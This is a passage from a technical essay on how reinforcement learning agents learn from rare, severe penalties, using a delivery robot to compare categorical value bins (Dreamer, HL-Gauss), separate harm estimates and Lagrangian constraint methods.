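Another approach, described in *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024), is to have the network assign probabilities to a fixed set of values instead of outputting a single number. The designer chooses these values, called bins, and the network's value estimate is their average, weighted by the probabilities. In the simplest version, called two-hot, a target between two bins becomes a pair of probabilities. With bins at 0 and 10, a target of 3 becomes 70% on 0 and 30% on 10.

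*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* introduces two-hot targets for Dreamer's rewards and returns, because these may be random, and keeps plain symlog regression for other predictions. The bins are spaced evenly on the symlog scale, but the network averages their values in ordinary units, so Dreamer avoids the error that squashing causes. If the network puts a probability of 0.0001 on −10,000 and the rest on 0, its estimate is −1, which is the correct mean.

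The training signal depends only on the probabilities, so an injury produces no larger a gradient at the network's output than any other surprise. Suppose the robot computes the probabilities from a table with one set of adjustable scores per action, and its learning rate is 0.1. One injury then moves a correct estimate of −1 to about −1.22, while an ordinary update with the same learning rate would move it by about 1,000. Over many trips, the estimate varies by roughly a third around the right answer, compared with a standard deviation of 23 for the ordinary method. Huber loss also limits the effect of each injury, but it loses the severity, which this method keeps in the bin's position.

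The drawback is slower learning about rare events. The robot still needs tens of thousands of trips, with a number of injuries among them, to correct its estimate of this risk. Small errors in the probabilities also matter more. Dreamer's outermost bins lie at about plus and minus 485 million, so a stray probability of one in a million on the lowest bin would subtract 485 from the estimate. Its designers found that randomly initialised networks could predict large rewards at the start of training and delay learning, so they initialised the output weights to zero.

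Dreamer's policy needs separate protection because its updates depend on the size of returns. Dreamer divides returns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, or by 1 if that gap is less than 1. If one return in 1,000 includes an injury, that return falls outside those percentiles, so ordinary differences between returns keep their size. Dividing by the standard deviation would shrink them about 300-fold. With the percentile gap, however, the injury enters the policy update at close to −10,000, rather than the −31.6 that dividing by the standard deviation would give, which keeps its severity but brings back some of the instability.

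In tests on 14 tasks, removing either the bins or the percentile scaling lowered Dreamer's average performance, though each technique mattered on only some tasks. The tests measured general performance, so they don't show how Dreamer would handle a rare catastrophe.

### A fixed range brings the cap back

Most networks of this type use evenly spaced bins over a much narrower range. If the robot's bins run from −100 to 100, the network represents an injury with the lowest bin, −100, which caps the penalty even though the designer hasn't changed the reward. If 101 bins instead cover −10,000 to 10,000, they are 200 apart, and a delivery shifts only 0.5% of the probability from one bin to the next.

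Farebrother and colleagues favour a variant called HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over about six neighbouring bins. With bins 200 apart, that blurs a single delivery over a range of about 1,200. In their experiments, HL-Gauss scored about twice as well as squared error when one network learned many Atari games, and 67% better on a large robot manipulation task. They attribute much of the benefit to HL-Gauss tolerating noisy and shifting targets. A designer could easily adopt the method for those reasons and add a cap without meaning to.

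The range can be tight in language-model training. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives its critic 101 bins and fits the range to each task's possible rewards, such as −1.1 to 1.1 for a search task whose rewards can be negative. That range suits rewards of about 1 in size, but if someone later added a penalty of 10,000 without changing it, the critic would represent the penalty as roughly −1.1. Extending the range to cover the penalty with evenly spaced bins of the same width would take about 460,000 bins.

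Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the network learn the ends of the range. Their method narrows the range to keep the bins fine, and widens it when too much of the target's probability falls outside. It matched HL-Gauss with a fixed range on most simulated control tasks and did better on several, notably those with humanoid robots. The learned range might still leave out a rare disaster. If the coverage requirement applies to the average over all training examples, leaving out an accident that happens once in 10,000 trips lowers coverage by only 0.01 percentage points, and the benefit of a narrower range could easily outweigh that.

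The table below shows what the robot would learn under each treatment if training went perfectly. The last column is the indifference point, under the same assumptions as before.

| Treatment of a penalty of 10,000 | Estimated penalty per trip at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk above which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| Pop-Art, bounded parts or Dreamer's bins | 1 | 0.01% |
| Square-root squashing | 0.039 | 0.21% |
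| Even bins from −100 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.99% |
| Symlog squashing | 0.0009 | 7.0% |
| Cap of 10 | 0.001 | 9.1% |

Pop-Art, bounded parts and Dreamer's bins leave the robot exactly as cautious as its penalty implies. If it waits because the designer overstated the penalty, better value learning only makes it reach that decision more reliably. Squashing and narrow ranges make the robot bolder by causing it to misjudge the risk. In a task with chance accidents, squashing with symlog affects the robot's decision whether to wait in the same way as cutting the penalty to about 13.

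### Estimating harm separately

The designer can also take the penalty out of the reward and train a second estimate that predicts only the probability of an injury. The robot then chooses the action with the highest

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) - L\,Q_{\text{harm}}(s,a)$$

The targets for the harm estimate are 0 and 1, and the robot applies the weight of 10,000 only when it compares actions. If another harm estimate covers damaged parcels and has a weight of 10, the robot can prefer a 2% chance of a damaged parcel to a 1% chance of an injury. The designer supplies the severities as constants, so no network has to learn them.

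Noise is still a problem, because an error of 0.0001 in the estimated risk changes the comparison by the value of a whole delivery. But the designer can now train the two estimates differently. Only the harm estimate needs the tiny learning rate that averages out rare accidents, though it will lag behind when the robot's behaviour changes. The designer can also show the harm network extra examples of accidents, as Lipton and colleagues did with their second network. The network then overstates the risk, so the designer has to correct its outputs before multiplying them by 10,000.

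None of this makes the robot less cautious, because the weight on an injury is the same as before.

### Letting training set the penalty

If the designer can say how much risk is acceptable, training can look for a penalty that achieves it. Write J_harm for the injury rate per trip and d for the limit. The robot maximises its task reward minus λ times its injuries, and after each round of training λ changes by

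$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\text{harm}} - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays below it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

Suppose the limit is one injury in 10,000 trips. Driving fast earns 1 per trip with an injury risk of 0.1%, and driving slowly earns 0.8 with a risk of 0.005%. Slow driving gives up 0.2 in reward and avoids 0.00095 injuries per trip, so it scores better once the penalty λ exceeds about 211. Training never needs a penalty anywhere near 10,000. If a designer starts λ far too high, it falls automatically, which corrects the resulting over-caution. Adjusting λ does not help if every useful route exceeds the limit, because the robot then has to wait. If even waiting exceeds the limit, λ grows without end and brings back the instability of very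 large penalties.

This rule can also paralyze an unskilled robot. A robot that has an accident on one trip in five exceeds the limit by about 0.2, so λ rises fastest when the robot is least skilled. Knox and colleagues recommend the opposite for self-driving cars. Once λ passes 4, the robot stops setting out. A parked robot is only 0.0001 below the limit, so λ then falls about 2,000 times more slowly than it rose.

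At a λ of about 211, fast and slow driving score the same, and λ tends to swing around that point while the robot switches between them. An augmented Lagrangian method damps the swings by making the weight on each injury depend on the current excess as well:

$$\text{weight} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_{\text{harm}} - d)\big)$$

The weight rises at once if the robot drives fast too often and falls if it does so too rarely. A robot that can choose at random then settles on driving fast on about 5% of trips, which meets the limit exactly. Without the multiplier λ, holding the injury rate to within 10% of the limit would take a ρ of about 21 million. With λ at 211, a moderate ρ is enough.

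Designers usually start with a small ρ and raise it when the excess isn't shrinking fast enough. For the novice, ρ has to start below 20, since 20 times an excess of 0.2 is already 4. A robot that learns slowly will also trigger increases, so raising ρ gradually prevents freezing only if the robot improves fast enough to stay ahead of the increases.

With constraints, the designer expresses severity by setting a stricter limit for injuries than for damaged parcels, but the limits don't specify how many damaged parcels are as bad as one injury. When the robot is comfortably below both limits, both weights are 0, so if it can't stop in time, it has no reason to swerve into a shelf instead of hitting a worker. The designer can prevent this by keeping the injury weight at 10,000 or more, but then the robot again refuses every trip with an injury risk above 0.01%, including trips that the limit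 was meant to allow.
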